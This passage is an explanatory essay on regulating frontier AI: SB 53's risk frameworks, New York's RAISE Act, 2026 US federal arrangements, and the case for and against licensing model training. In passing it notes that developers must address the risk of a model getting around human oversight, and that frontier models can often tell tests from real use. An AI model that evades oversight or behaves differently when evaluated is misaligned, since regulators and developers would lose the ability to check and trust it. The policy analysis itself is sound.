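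These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

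SB 53 is unusually explicit about internal use. A large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it has proposed. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests.

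The law lets the developer set its own thresholds and decide how strong its security should be. But the state's attorney general can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a voluntary policy becomes binding until the developer changes it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what one day of idle chips would cost the invented developer. Under the EU Act, a company with $40 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

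SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules for stolen model weights. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a state stole a model for its own use, the developer might not have to report it.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the terms Hochul announced, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

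### The US federal arrangements of 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

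*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. This fits the government's power better than its procedure, because licensing systems normally have published criteria that applicants can try to meet. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The 30 days also count back from a release, so they give officials no view of models that are still in training or that the company keeps for itself.

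On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

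### Proposals for a licence to train

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report what they are building, and enforce the standards. One option for enforcement was a supervisory authority that could punish violations. Another was to require licenses for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them. They were cautious about licensing, warning that governments could regulate too much as well as too slowly. They also argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, although some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

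*Certified Safe* (2024) works out a licensing scheme in detail. It borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Any planned model above a large compute threshold would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will progress, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
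2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator sets out the conditions of release and the safeguards that must continue afterwards.

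The main argument for requiring a licence before training is that the weights need protection from the first checkpoint. A licence required only at release would not reduce the invented developer's 3% risk of theft or leak before release, whereas a training authorisation could require the developer to have its security working before training starts.

A regulator that waits for a release would also never review some models. If the invented developer trained four models above the threshold and sold one, a release licence would cover only that one. It would not have covered OpenAI's research model. A law that applied from the start of training would also avoid the EU's dispute, because it wouldn't matter whether a model had reached the market.

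*Certified Safe* adds that developers know far more about their models than the public or the government does, and that needing approval gives them a strong reason to share what they know. Only a few companies can afford frontier training, and they develop their models in similar ways, so a regulator would have few applicants and could follow one procedure for all of them.

### The case against a licence

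A licence could be expensive, mostly because the developer would have to wait for it. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days. If idle chips cost the invented developer $1 million a day, reviews of those lengths would cost it $60 million and $180 million. The developer could avoid much of this cost by applying when it orders the chips, but it would then have to settle its plans early, and researchers often change their methods shortly before a training run.

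Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. If an application cost, say, $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Critics can point out that *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. A fixed compute threshold would exempt small developers at first but cover more of them every year. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

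Weak forecasts are a more basic problem. The hypothetical developer could not tell in advance whether its model would cross the threshold for hacking, and a regulator would have no better information. The regulator could refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and officials who expect more blame for approving a dangerous one would tend to refuse.

This objection applies most strongly to a regulator that tries to decide in advance whether a model will be safe. A narrower licence could require only that the developer's security has withstood a simulated theft, that its test environments are sealed, and that it will stop at agreed checkpoints if the scores are too high. A regulator can check these conditions without an accurate forecast, but it still needs a rough one to decide how strong the security should be.

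Regulators also lack staff to do the checking. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafters of the EU chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. They urged the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits technical staff quickly and pays them far more than is usual in government.

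A short-staffed regulator may end up relying on the companies it regulates. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Enforcement would be harder before training than at release. A regulator can see that a product is on sale, but a company could train a model, or use it internally, without telling anyone. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved use as one of the main challenges to its scheme, and calls for better ways to detect large training runs and stronger whistleblower protections.

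Licensing could also help foreign rivals catch up. The EU can apply its rules to foreign companies because they want to sell in Europe, but a licence to train binds only those who train within a government's reach. If reviews added 180 days to every American model and nothing to Chinese ones, they would wipe out the 93-day lead over the best Chinese open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. This objection is weaker against security conditions, because rivals could also catch up by stealing model weights, so a government worried about losing its lead has reason to require developers to protect them.

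### Where the comparisons with pathogens, aircraft and drugs fail

Rules for dangerous pathogens are the closest precedent for controlling a model before anyone sells it. A US laboratory must register with the federal government before it may hold any pathogen on an official list, because the danger begins with possession. The comparison supports strict security from the first checkpoint. It works less well for deciding which models need a licence, since scientists already know what a listed pathogen can do, but nobody knows exactly what a planned model will be able to do. Society also loses much less when a regulator refuses a laboratory permission to keep a virus than when it refuses a model that millions of people would use.

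The two hazards also spread differently. An escaped virus can multiply by itself, while a thief needs expensive chips to run a stolen model. But the thief can copy the model perfectly and send it abroad overnight, and a quarantine would not recover it.

An aircraft maker needs a special certificate from the FAA to fly an experimental prototype, and a further approval of the design before it can sell the aircraft. *Certified Safe* has two similar stages, permission to train and then permission to release. But a half-trained model can already run, whereas a half-built aircraft can't fly or crash. The FAA can also ground a prototype that turns out to be unsafe, while nobody can stop a stolen copy of a model from being used.

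Aviation also has much better tests. Engineers know what makes a wing fail, and a wing that passes a load test will bear the same load in service. Frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use, and there is no agreed list of requirements that would make one safe. *Certified Safe* accepts that specifying such requirements and finding reliable experiments for them are among the hardest parts of its proposal. As evidence that the FAA's process works, it cites just two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. Even so, AI regulators don't yet have a comparable way to match that record.

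*Certified Safe* also compares AI with medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, and Congress responded with the 1938 law. The case strongly supports testing before sale but only weakly supports licensing development, because the drug harmed only people who took it, whereas an AI model stolen before release could be used to attack a hospital's computers.
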